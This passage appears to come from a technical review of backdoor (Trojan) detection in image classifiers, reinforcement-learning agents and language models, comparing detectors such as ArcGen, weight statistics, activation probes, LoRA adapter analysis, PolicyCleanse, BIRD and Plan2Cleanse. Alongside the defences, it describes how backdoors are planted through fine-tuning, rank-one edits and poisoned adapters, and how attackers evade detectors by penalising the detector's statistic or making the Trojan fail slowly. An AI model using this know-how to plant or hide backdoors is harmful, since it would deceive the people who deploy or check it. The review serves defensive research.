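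ArcGen beats both earlier detectors on every held-out architecture in all three datasets. Its largest gain over MNTD is 42.5 percentage points, on traffic-sign networks built on MobileNetV2 with the faint trigger, where the AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.97. Other gains are tiny, such as on digits with a patch trigger, where ArcGen scores 0.822 on ShuffleNetV2 and MNTD scores 0.819. ArcGen is the worst of the three on Simple CNN, which was in the training set of all the detectors.

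For ImageNet photographs in ten classes, the training set had only 64 benign and 64 backdoored networks for each of three convolutional architectures, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. The held-out architectures included three vision transformers, which are built quite differently from convolutional networks. With the patch trigger, ArcGen scored 0.81, 0.80 and 0.88 on the three transformers.

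ArcGen also detected backdoors whose trigger it had not seen in training. Yang and colleagues tested it on digit classifiers with a trigger of wavy stripes, and it scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on the three held-out architectures, compared with 0.69 to 0.82 for MNTD. An attacker who knows the whole detector can do more damage. When Yang and colleagues trained traffic-sign networks to get a benign score, ArcGen's AUC over all six architectures fell from 0.87 to 0.69.

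The overall AUC also matters because a buyer with black-box access may not know a network's architecture, so scores have to be comparable between architectures as well as within them. On CIFAR-10 photographs with a patch trigger, ArcGen's six separate AUCs average 0.88, but its AUC for all the networks together is 0.80. Most likely, benign networks of some architectures still score higher than backdoored networks of others, which would mean the alignment is incomplete.

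### How new is a new architecture?

Unfamiliarity isn't the only reason that the held-out networks are hard. Yang and colleagues also ran MM-BD, an existing method that flags a network if one class can outscore the rest by an unusually large margin. It learns nothing from labelled models, so no architecture is new to it. On traffic signs it scored 0.95 on SENet18 and 0.96 on ResNet18, but only 0.79, 0.74 and 0.49 on MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. The three architectures that happened to be held out are harder in general, at least for this method. (It also did better than MNTD on two of them, so on a new architecture a defender might be better off without the labelled models.)

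But detection also depends heavily on which architectures are in the training set. When Yang and colleagues added MobileNetV2 to the three training architectures, MNTD's AUC on it rose from 0.57 to 0.87. ArcGen's AUC on ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 varied widely across eight training sets for traffic signs, none of which contained either architecture.

| Architectures in the training set | ArcGen on ShuffleNetV2 | ArcGen on EfficientNetB0 |
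|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN, SENet18 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2, ResNet18 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2, SENet18 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| MobileNetV2, ResNet18 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| MobileNetV2, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Yang and colleagues were puzzled that training on two architectures sometimes worked better than training on three, and left the question to future work. The choice of architectures may explain it. In the table, every detector trained with MobileNetV2 has an AUC of at least 0.73 on EfficientNetB0, while the two trained without it have 0.62 or less. EfficientNetB0 is built largely from the kind of block that MobileNetV2 introduced, so training on MobileNetV2 covers much of EfficientNetB0's structure.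 Including Simple CNN seems to hurt detection. Removing it from the set of four raises the AUC on EfficientNetB0 from 0.73 to 0.90, perhaps because the features that such a plain network shares with the others are not the most useful ones.

If this is right, "unseen" is a matter of degree, and a defender should use the available computing time to cover families of architectures. Training the 1,536 networks for one dataset took about 15 minutes each, or 48 hours in total on eight 2022-era graphics cards, and each extra architecture would add 16 hours.

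### Which parts of ArcGen matter

Yang and colleagues removed each part in turn and retrained the traffic-sign detector to see what that part contributes. These are the AUCs for the patch trigger, with the original training set of Simple CNN, SENet18 and ResNet18.

| Version | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 | All six architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
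| No L_sample | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| No L_distribution | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Neither alignment loss | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| No architecture randomisation | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Alignment layers moved into the classifier | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Either alignment loss alone gives most of ArcGen's improvement over MNTD. Removing one lowers overall performance by 0.01 to 0.03, while removing both lowers it to roughly MNTD's level, so the additional layers give no benefit by themselves.

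The version in the last row fails even on the architectures it trained on, scoring between 0.51 and 0.53. Moving the layers leaves the network the same size, but the discriminator now receives the raw probabilities. Training can then hide the architecture only by changing the queries, and Yang and colleagues found that it did not converge. The result shows that the alignment losses need the alignment layers, but a detector without either can still do well on familiar architectures, as MNTD does.

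### Why the earlier detectors seemed to transfer

Xu and colleagues reported AUCs between 0.81 and 0.90 when they tested MNTD on architectures missing from its training set, but Yang and colleagues got about 0.5. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

Xu and colleagues trained their detector on five architectures and held out a sixth, so it had more variety to learn from. Some of the five were closely related to the sixth, such as ResNet-50 when ResNet-18 was held out. This similarity can't fully explain the results, since the detector scored higher on the two architectures without a close relative, MobileNet (0.88) and GoogLeNet (0.86), than on either ResNet.

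Their networks only distinguished dogs from cats. Each query to a two-class network yields one independent number, because the two probabilities add up to one, whereas a query to a network that classifies 43 traffic signs yields 42, which gives architectures many more ways to differ. The digit results fit this explanation only loosely, since MNTD scored 0.82 on ShuffleNetV2 but 0.58 on EfficientNetB0.

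The earlier test was also small, with 16 benign and 16 backdoored networks of each architecture. At that size, an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the scores show that MNTD was well above chance but give little evidence about which architectures were hard. Xu and colleagues didn't report how the same detector did on architectures it was trained on, so the size of any drop in performance on unseen ones is unknown.

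In Yang and colleagues' experiments, MNTD scores only about 0.7 on CIFAR-10 networks, even on architectures it was trained on, whereas Xu and colleagues got 0.92 with a similar trigger. This may be because the newer networks are trained much better, with an accuracy of about 90% instead of 61%. Qiu and colleagues had already found that MNTD fails when the test networks train for longer. The lower score could also come from training one detector to cover three architectures.

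The comparison with litmus patterns is harder to interpret. Kolouri and colleagues say that their patterns work across architectures, and they reported an AUC of 0.96 for traffic-sign networks built on ResNet18. Yang and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.64 with litmus patterns on ResNet18, even though that architecture was in the training set. The patterns therefore performed poorly even without a change of architecture. The difference in triggers probably matters, since Kolouri and colleagues used a small handmade set and Yang and colleagues used a broad random mixture.

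ArcGen's task is easier than MNTD's in one respect, because the defender gets 45% of the training images, compared with 2% in most of the MNTD experiments. With that much data, the defender can train networks about as accurate as the suspect ones. On traffic signs, the two groups' benign networks average 95.5% and 95.2% accuracy. ArcGen's results therefore don't show how well it works for defenders with little data, who are the most likely to download a model.

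### What an agent version would need

Yang and colleagues used only image classifiers in ArcGen and tested no agents. Each detector works only for a fixed number of classes, and they say that a different number requires retraining.

Most of ArcGen's method would work for agents that share an environment and have no memory, because the queries and outputs have the same form whatever the network's layers. But the public TrojAI agents allow only a limited test. LavaWorld has two architectures, so holding one out leaves only one for training, with no other to align it with. Modified Safety Gymnasium has four, so holding one out would leave about 60 training agents across three architectures. However, these are all fully connected networks that differ only in depth and width.

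L_sample requires models of several architectures with the same backdoor. Randomized LavaWorld suits it well because all the triggers are alike, but for the other rounds a defender might have to train matched sets of models.

Agents with different tasks are much harder to cover with one detector, because a LavaWorld agent and a Safety Gymnasium robot share neither observations nor actions. Each task needs its own queries, and the features would have to be quantities that exist for every agent, such as how confident it is or how sharply its actions change when the observation changes slightly. For example, SRI used quantiles of output scores to let one detector cover several text tasks. These quantiles don't record which output a score belongs to, so they lose any evidence that an agent favours one particular action.

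Even those quantities would need a baseline, since high confidence may be normal in an empty gridworld and suspicious in a crowded one. The defender could train a few benign agents on each task and measure how many standard deviations a suspect lies from them before applying a shared classifier. This would take less work than making a full labelled set for every task. It's also unclear what would count as the same backdoor in two environments. Walking into lava and driving to a red hazard are both harmful detours, but a detector might not score them alike.

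The closest evidence on this from ArcGen is modest. Yang and colleagues trained it on networks for ten ImageNet classes and tested it on networks for ten others. With the patch trigger, its AUCs on the five held-out architectures fell from 0.80–0.94 to 0.73–0.83. The images still had the same format and the outputs the same length, so two agents with different sensors would differ more than these networks did. SRI's Jacobian detector may have transferred between two gridworlds, but those also share the form of their observations and actions.

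### Moving a method to another domain

Reese and colleagues conclude that generalisation between TrojAI's domains, such as images, text and malware, was limited. A technique that worked for images often failed for language, and even when the general idea still applied, adapting it took the teams significant work.

ICSI's weight statistics worked very well on both malware classifiers and LavaWorld agents, but ICSI had labelled models for each round. This is evidence that the method works on different kinds of models, but not that a detector trained on malware classifiers could tell whether an agent is backdoored. ArcGen's results suggest that detection can be difficult even when the new models differ from the training models only in architecture and do the same task.

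Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors were robust to changes of architecture and source dataset, though not to changes in training settings. The architecture result seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, but the two findings are compatible if the TrojAI detectors had mostly trained on the architectures they were tested on. Robustness would then mean that a detector performs about equally well on each familiar architecture.

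Sensitivity to training settings is a problem for ArcGen too. Its losses remove differences between architectures, but not differences in how long networks trained. A defender could in principle vary the length of training and train the discriminator to predict that as well, but Yang and colleagues didn't try this.

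## Language models: much larger networks and very few labelled examples

Developers can also build an agent on a large language model, which reads its observations as text and writes its actions as text. A Trojan in such an agent would usually be in the language model's weights. No TrojAI round tested these agents, and Reese and colleagues list them among the gaps the programme left, so the evidence comes from tests of language models on their own. These models are thousands of times larger than the gridworld agents, and each labelled example costs far more to make.

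### A dozen examples instead of hundreds

| Round | Training models | Test models | Average size of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld agents, July 2023 | 238 | 238 | 0.3 megabytes |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 | 570 megabytes |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | 12.7 gigabytes |
| Language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | 2.2 gigabytes |

The evaluators made 209 models for the April 2024 round by fine-tuning public ones, and released 24. A Trojaned model qualified only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time and it scored above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

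The Trojans in the April round paired a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed reply, which made them easy to find. Fine-tuning had repeated phrases like "mercury laboratory thermometer" so often that a model given only "mercury" would complete the phrase. For later models, the evaluators kept fixed trigger phrases but varied the reply. One such model answers the user's question correctly and then advertises a fictional product, often one it has invented to suit the question.

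Four teams' detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC on the April test set, but that set had only 12 models, too few to measure accuracy well. If half of them were Trojaned, a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.90 would still score every Trojaned model above every clean one about one time in five. This assumes its scores are normally distributed with equal variance in the two groups. A team that submits several versions has a better chance of getting a perfect result.

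With so few examples, teams also looked for detection methods that did not need a large labelled set. Reese and colleagues describe one of the most successful, which trains several "student" models to copy the suspect model and then runs a statistical test on L1 norms. A poisoned model differs from its students in ways that a clean model does not, presumably because the students learn the poisoned model's ordinary behaviour but not the Trojan.

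### Does a larger network hide a Trojan better?

Suppose a Trojan has to raise one action's score by 10, and n weights each multiply an input of 1 when the trigger is present. Each weight has to rise by 0.1 if there are 100 of them, but by 0.001 if there are 10,000. Ordinary weights also tend to be smaller in a wider layer. If their standard deviation is 1/√n, the Trojan shifts each weight by a full standard deviation in the small layer but only a tenth of one in the large layer, so no single weight in the large layer looks unusual.

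But the sum of those weights reveals the Trojan equally well in both layers. Without a Trojan, the sum has a standard deviation of 1 (√n times 1/√n), and the Trojan shifts it by 10. A detector programmed to add up the right weights would work as well on the large layer as on the small one. Otherwise, it has to learn the right combination from labelled examples, which gets harder as the number of weights grows.

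The ICSI team found that its weight-statistics detector became less accurate as networks grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. Reese and colleagues show this decline in a graph without stating how large it was, and they warn against reading too much into it. Larger networks yield more features, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid overfitting. The networks also differed in architecture, which can itself affect detection.

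The first of these confounders also affects any comparison between TrojAI's rounds, because the labelled sets shrank as the models grew. A detector that did well on LavaWorld and badly on language models might have failed because the models were larger or because it had a twentieth as many labelled examples. Separating these explanations would require training the LavaWorld detectors on only 12 agents, which would take little compute.

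An attacker can also make a very compact change. Rank-One Model Editing, a technique for changing single facts in a language model, adds the product of a column of numbers and a row of numbers to one weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 8,192 numbers can specify a change to all 16.8 million weights. BadEdit builds on this technique. In tests on models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, its triggers often worked nearly every time, with hardly any loss of ordinary performance. Changing a few matrices would barely affect statistics for the whole model, but it might noticeably change the singular values of the edited matrices.

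### Measuring how much of a network is in use

TrojAI's evaluators also studied capacity in networks small enough to simulate in a web browser. These networks classify dots on a plane as blue or orange, and a Trojan is a patch of one colour inside the other colour's region. They reasoned that a network with a Trojan has more to store, so it should leave less of its capacity unused.

To measure this, the evaluators record for each dot which units in a layer have a positive output. A layer of three units has eight possible patterns. If q is the share of a class's dots that produce a given pattern, the layer's inefficiency for that class is

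D = Σ q·log₂ q − log₂(m/n),

where m is the number of classes and n is the number of possible patterns. With two classes and eight patterns, the last term adds 2. If all the blue dots produce the same pattern, D is 2. If they split evenly between two patterns, D is 1, and if they split between four, it is 0. A Trojan that makes the network use a second pattern for blue dots would therefore lower D from 2 to 1.

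With an orange Trojan inside the blue region, inefficiency fell by at least 0.45 for blue and rose by at least 0.70 for orange. This is weak evidence, because the measure had a standard deviation of up to about 0.46 across networks retrained from different starting weights. The differences almost disappeared with two interlocking spirals, a harder pattern to learn. This conflicts with Reese and colleagues' suggestion elsewhere that Trojans should stand out more when a hard task takes up most of a network's capacity. But the spiral Trojan also affected both classes instead of one, so the comparison isn't a clear test of that suggestion.

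These comparisons all used networks with six hidden layers of eight units, so they don't show how detection changes with size. The evaluators later applied a similar measure to four image classifiers, three poisoned and one clean, with the much larger ResNet101 architecture. Some values of the measure appeared in all three poisoned networks and not in the clean one, but one clean network isn't enough to tell how much clean networks vary. Processing one model with 2,500 images took 24 minutes and 141 gigabytes of memory.

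### Probing activations for an active Trojan

Linear probing uses a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, to detect whether the Trojan is active on that text. It classifies single inputs, whereas the detectors in the earlier sections classify whole models. Training a probe requires knowing the trigger.

Reese and colleagues report probes for the Trojans in 40 of the 209 models from the April 2024 round. For each Trojan, they took ordinary questions and answers, inserted the trigger at a random point in half of them, and removed any text after the trigger. They labelled a text as active if it contained the trigger and the model produced the Trojan's reply within the next 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). They saved the model's activations at the last token of each text, both at the input and after each of the model's 32 blocks of layers.

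Training a probe takes only two averages. If μ₁ is the average activation over the active texts and μ₀ the average over the rest, the probe gives a new activation h the score

s = (μ₁ − μ₀) · h.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with μ₁ = (3, 1) and μ₀ = (1, 2). The difference is (2, −1). An activation of (2.5, 1) scores 4 and one of (1, 1.5) scores 0.5, so a threshold of 2.5 would label the first as active and the second as inactive.

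A probe could score well by detecting only the last word of the trigger. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second set of probes on data where the clean texts ended with that same word but lacked the rest of the phrase. These probes did no better than chance on the raw input. Their accuracy rose over the first few blocks and levelled off after about the fourth, which suggests that the model has detected the full trigger by then.

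The researchers took the ROC-AUC of the best block for each Trojan, which gave a median of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. Choosing the best block on the test texts inflates these figures slightly. The results depended heavily on how the evaluators had inserted the Trojan. The mean was 0.998 when fine-tuning placed the reply immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the reply could come anywhere later in the text. One likely reason is that a model about to write a fixed reply must already represent the reply's first word at the last token, so the probe may detect the coming reply more than the Trojan itself.

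Probes could be useful for monitoring a model whose trigger is already known, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't make the texts needed to train them. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which need no labels and break activations down into thousands of simpler features. They trained these on one clean and one poisoned question-answering model. Some features matched recognisable ideas, such as quantity or music, but the researchers found none they could link to the Trojan.

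### Adapters and a known source model

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models and loses much of its effectiveness on large, complex ones, where the traces of a Trojan become statistically insignificant. They call traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models. But two studies from 2026 report perfect detection from weights alone in models with billions of parameters. Both examine adapters, small add-ons that adjust a public model for a new task.

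The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the public model's weight matrix W unchanged and adds

ΔW = B·A,

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. For a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, B is 3,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 3,000. Together they hold 96,000 numbers, compared with 9 million in W.

An adapter contains the difference between a fine-tuned model and its source model, so someone who downloads one doesn't have to identify the source and subtract its weights. Adapters for the same public model also keep its hidden units in the same order. They take little compute to train, so a defender can train hundreds as labelled examples.

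Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, tested the detection of poisoned LoRA adapters for three public models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they built the detector from 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on another 50 of each. The poisoned adapters respond to either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and the trigger appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of their training data.

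Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute five statistics of ΔW for each of the four matrices in one attention layer, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. They pass the resulting 20 numbers to logistic regression. ICSI's detector also uses three of these statistics: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm and the kurtosis. The other two measure how concentrated the singular values are. If an update has singular values of 4, 4, 4 and 4, the largest accounts for 25% of the total and the entropy of the shares is 1.39. If the values are 13, 1, 1 and 1, the largest accounts for 81% and the entropy falls to 0.69. The researchers expected Trojans to produce the second kind of update, because a rule that links one trigger to one response is simple and can dominate the change.

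The table gives the AUC of each statistic used alone on the adapters for building the detector, averaged over the four matrices.

| Statistic of the update | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Largest singular value's share of the total | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy of the singular values | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
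| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Together, the 20 numbers separated the test adapters perfectly for all three models. Accuracy was also 100% at a threshold chosen before the test, so these detectors did not have the threshold problem that Qiu and colleagues found in Meta Neural Trojan Detection.

The test was fairly easy, though. It used the same two triggers as the training set, and its benign adapters came from four of the same eight datasets. The main experiments also applied the adapters at a single layer, so the detector did not have to search for the affected layer. If the poisoned adapters came from a narrower mix of tasks than the benign ones, the detector could have learned that difference instead of signs of a backdoor. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 benign adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6%, which would mean almost 600 false alarms on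 a site with 10,000 benign adapters.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines adapters that alter 196 matrices across all 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. It also reports perfect separation, but with simple norms of the updates, which were among the weakest statistics in the other study. The two results suggest that the most useful statistic depends on how the adapters were made. Because training settings also affect norms, a detector based on them needs testing on benign adapters with different training lengths and learning rates.

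Like the norms in ICSI's detector, one of the features in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* is easy to manipulate by rescaling. The feature is the ratio of the norms of the LoRA matrices B and A, so doubling B and halving A quadruples it without changing their product. Statistics of the product avoid this problem.

These studies contradict the programme's conclusion if it means that weight analysis must fail on any model with billions of parameters. They do not settle the harder case, in which an attacker fine-tunes all of a large model's weights and the defender has a dozen labelled examples. The studies' task was easier because an adapter limits where the Trojan can be, and hundreds of labelled adapters let the classifier learn which statistics matter.

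Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume the attacker isn't trying to evade their detector. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows how much that assumption can matter for a method that needs no labelled models. The method computes a statistic from a fine-tuned language model's weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. The top-ranked token was correct in 12 of 14 models whose attackers had left the layers the method uses untouched, and in 10 of 12 whose attackers had retrained those layers on clean data to disguise the backdoor.

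When the attacker instead penalised the statistic in the training loss, the method failed on all eight models, while the trigger still worked every time and clean accuracy did not change. In each model, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere. A classifier trained on labelled examples might learn which places to rely on. An attacker who had that classifier could then add its score to the loss too, which is how Xu and colleagues defeated their own detector.

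## Searching for the trigger instead: PolicyCleanse, BIRD and Plan2Cleanse

A defender who has one suspect agent and a copy of its environment, but no labelled models, can't train a classifier. They can still search for something that makes the agent fail, which is trigger inversion applied to agents. The search varies only what the agent observes and keeps its weights fixed.

### PolicyCleanse

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies games between two simulated robots. In Run to Goal, two four-legged "ants" or two humanoids race to opposite finish lines. In You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid has to get past another, and in Sumo, each robot tries to make the other fall. The trigger is a sequence of movements by the opponent, so an attacker can set off the Trojan just by making those movements during play.

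The backdoored agents come from an earlier attack called BackdooRL. The attacker trains one policy to win and another to lose as fast as possible. A recurrent network then learns to imitate the first policy until the trigger appears, and the second afterwards. The trigger normally lasts 25 steps. A humanoid's movement takes 17 numbers per step, so a trigger of that length is 425 numbers.

PolicyCleanse relies on the fact that a triggered agent keeps failing even if its opponent then stands still. A benign agent may lose to a strong opponent, but it shouldn't fail against one that isn't moving.

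The defender freezes the suspect agent and trains an opponent against it. For the first N steps of each episode (40 for ants, 10 for humanoids), the opponent moves, and at every step it earns the negative of the suspect's reward. It then stands still for 50 steps while the defender adds up

R_sum = −(r₁ + r₂ + … + r₅₀),

where the r's are the suspect's rewards during the wait. If R_sum reaches a threshold T, the opponent gets a bonus of 1,000, and otherwise it loses 1,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning then favours movements that earn the bonus.

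For ants, the threshold comes from the suspect itself. The defender runs it 500 times against a motionless opponent, records R_sum each time, and sets

T = median + 4 · 1.4826 · MAD,

where MAD is the median distance of the values from their median. Suppose there were only five runs, in which the suspect earned 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The median of R_sum is −10 and the MAD is 1, so T is about −4.1. Any movements after which the agent earns 4.1 or less then count as a trigger. For humanoids, the rule is simply that the agent falls over.

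The starting position can affect whether a trigger works, so the defender repeats the search with different random seeds and flags the agent if any search succeeds.

Guo, Li and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 benign agents for each agent type and environment, using 500 seeds. They included weaker Trojans that make the agent stand still or move at random. Within 2,000 training iterations, the searches found a trigger for at least 11.6% of seeds on backdoored ants and 36.6% on backdoored humanoids. The searches found no triggers on benign agents, so the method classified every agent correctly.

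Guo, Li and colleagues also say that three seeds are enough to catch every backdoored agent. This can't hold for the hardest group of ants. If each search succeeds 11.6% of the time and the searches are independent, three searches find a trigger only 31% of the time, and 38 searches are needed to reach 99%.

The lack of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems. All the backdoored agents are recurrent, but the benign agents in Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass have no memory, so once the opponent stands still, they have no record of what it did and are less likely to keep failing. Benign recurrent agents would have been a harder test. The benign agents in Sumo are recurrent, but the backdoored agents in that game are so sensitive that even an untrained opponent may trigger them.

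An attacker who knows about PolicyCleanse can evade it by making the Trojan fail slowly, so that the suspect's reward stays above the threshold during the wait. Guo, Li and colleagues tried this on one agent in each of four games, and it worked in all of them, but the agents took 14% to 59% longer to fail and the attack became at least 19.6% less effective.

### BIRD

BIRD can look for patches added to an observation as well as for an opponent's movements. It uses the suspect's value network, which predicts future reward. Because attackers often reward the Trojan behaviour during training, Chen, Guo and colleagues reason, this network learns to expect a high reward whenever the trigger is present. The defender looks for a change Δ to the observation s that maximises the average of

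Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ)) − λ₁·‖Δ‖₁ − λ₂·(roughness of Δ),

where Q is the predicted reward for the action that the policy π chooses. The norm ‖Δ‖₁ adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixels, and roughness adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Without these penalties, the search tends to return scattered noise for benign and backdoored agents alike. With them, it favours a small, solid patch.

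The defender then adds Δ at every step and measures the reward that the agent really earns:

φ = (reward with Δ − reward without Δ) / (largest possible difference in reward).

BIRD flags the agent if φ is −0.9 or lower. For example, the true trigger in Space Invaders cuts the average score from 610 to 19. If the largest possible difference is 610, φ is −0.97. Nobody has poisoned a benign agent's predictions, so a change that raises them should improve its play or make little difference.

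Chen, Guo and colleagues tested BIRD against three attacks in ten environments: six Atari games with patch triggers, three two-robot games with BackdooRL triggers, and a StarCraft game played by a team of agents. Each test used five backdoored and five benign policies. The F1 score was 1.0 on Space Invaders and on one of the two kinds of StarCraft agent, 0.91 on the Atari game Qbert, and 0.67 on You Shall Not Pass.

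With five policies of each kind, an F1 score of 0.91 means one false alarm and no misses. The score of 0.67 is less useful, because a detector that flagged all ten policies would get the same score. BIRD may be poorly suited to BackdooRL, whose agents learn by imitation, so their value networks may never have been trained on a poisoned reward. The threshold may also be too strict for this game, since even the true trigger lowers the win rate only from 53% to 17%, a relative fall of 69%.

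BIRD scored between 0.83 and 1.0 on Space Invaders when Chen, Guo and colleagues varied the trigger's shape and size and how often it appeared in training. They used the same five benign policies each time. Two of the scores imply false alarms, although there were none in the original test, so whether BIRD flags a benign agent seems to depend partly on luck in the search.

### Plan2Cleanse

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from game-playing programs. The defender uses a simulator to build a tree of possible opponent movements and mostly searches the branches that hurt the suspect most. This requires access to the suspect's actions and rewards but not its weights.

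At each point in the tree, the search sometimes tries a completely random action. Otherwise it picks one from the region around the most damaging action so far, which contains every action closer to that one than to any other already tried. Suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the search has tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. If 0.5 did the most damage, the search picks its next action from between 0.3 and 0.65. The region shrinks as the search tries more actions inside it.

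After simulating an action a in state s, the search updates its estimate of the damage:

Q(s, a) = −r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the suspect's reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is a possible next action, and γ gives slightly less weight to later damage. The maximum matters because a trigger may be a single path among thousands of harmless ones. An average over all the continuations would hide it. Finally, the defender replays the most damaging sequences to see whether they reliably cause the failure.

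Replaying is important because such a long search will produce some bad episodes by chance. If a benign agent's rewards were normally distributed, about one episode in 32,000 would cross PolicyCleanse's threshold for ants. Plan2Cleanse uses nearly the same threshold, and its tests allow 500 searches of up to 1,000 episodes each, enough for about 16 episodes to cross it by chance. Chen, Chin and colleagues report that the full procedure found no triggers on benign models.

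They made ten backdoored agents for each environment. Besides Run to Goal, they used a simulated mobile network in which the suspect agent assigns users to base stations and the attacker controls one user's signals. The table gives the share of searches that found a trigger. "Responsiveness" is how readily the Trojan reacts to its trigger.

| Environment | What counts as a trigger | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
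|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | reward far below that after random movements | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Humanoids | the agent falls | 0.03 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Mobile network, high responsiveness | another user's stable connection drops | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Mobile network, moderate responsiveness | same | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Mobile network, minimal responsiveness | same | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.74 |

Planning helps most when the Trojan rarely reacts. It also finds a humanoid's trigger faster, in 46 simulated steps on average, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. But random movements find triggers in ants about as often as PolicyCleanse does, so these ants are a weak test of a search method.

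A defender can repeat a search that fails. At a success rate of 0.74, at least one of three independent searches would find a trigger 98% of the time. This estimate is too high for some agents, because the success rate varied a lot between them.

Plan2Cleanse works differently on Atari games. The defender divides each frame into 49 cells and paints over them one at a time. If only one of the cells changes the agent's action when painted over, that cell gets a vote. This method needs some frames that already contain the trigger, which a defender with only a clean environment doesn't have. In the detection test, a tenth of the frames contained it.

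The Atari rule also seems to depend on knowing beforehand which agent is backdoored. For one backdoored agent, 1,000 frames produced 15 votes, 14 of them for the right cell. A benign agent produced 18 votes, nine of them for the same cell. Chen, Chin and colleagues dismiss the benign result because nine votes is less than 1% of the frames, but 14 votes is only 1.4%. Their acceptance rule has no such cut-off and requires only that one cell get more votes than any other.

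### Settings chosen on known backdoored agents

None of these methods trains on labelled models, but labelled models can still influence their settings. Guo, Li and colleagues chose how many steps the opponent moves for partly using a separate set of backdoored agents. Plan2Cleanse searches 60 steps ahead for ants and 10 for humanoids. Its results are stable over a broad range of depths, but only tests on known backdoored agents could show this. Requiring a humanoid to fall also assumes that the defender knows how the Trojan will make it fail.

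BIRD comes closest to avoiding the problem. Chen, Guo and colleagues fixed the threshold at −0.9 without using clean policies, assuming that every agent plays almost perfectly without the trigger. They say weaker agents need a different threshold, which a buyer would have to choose without any examples.

Still, a few known backdoored agents may be enough to choose a search length, far fewer than the 238 labelled agents used to train the LavaWorld classifiers.

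### Comparison with trained classifiers

| Method | Access to the suspect | Environment | Triggers it can find | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | weights | none | similar to those in the labelled set | probability |
| Jacobian classifier | policy and value networks | clean observations | similar to those in the labelled set | probability |
| PolicyCleanse | actions and rewards | simulator with a controllable opponent | an opponent's movements | a sequence of movements |
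| BIRD | policy and value networks | simulator | small patches or an opponent's movements | a change to the observation |
| Plan2Cleanse | actions and rewards | simulator | an opponent's movements, or patches in frames that contain them | a sequence of movements or a location |

Searching takes much longer per agent than running a trained classifier. A full PolicyCleanse run took about six hours on one graphics card, while ICSI's weight-statistics detector took about 2.6 seconds per LavaWorld agent. At six hours each, checking 10,000 agents would take almost seven years on one card. If a classifier first narrowed them down to 590, as in the earlier example, searching those would take about five months. For someone with a single agent to check, a six-hour search takes far less computing than training hundreds of other agents to build a classifier.

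The success of a search also depends heavily on the form of the trigger. LavaWorld's triggers use only 196 possible constants, so a defender who knew this could try them all in minutes. BIRD would probably never find them, because it looks for small patches and these triggers change the whole observation. A classifier trained on LavaWorld agents needs no description of the trigger.

The trigger in Colorful Memory would be hard to find even for a defender who knew that it was a pattern of wall colours. A guided search can improve on partly correct guesses only if they worsen the agent's behaviour somewhat, and these agents learned to ignore near matches.

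The methods also need a definition of failure. All three look for a loss of reward or a specific accident, such as a fall. They could miss a Trojan that causes harm without either, such as one that makes a delivery robot detour past a camera when triggered but still arrive on time. Chen, Chin and colleagues point out that defenders can add their own definitions of bad behaviour, but they would have to anticipate this kind of detour to include it.

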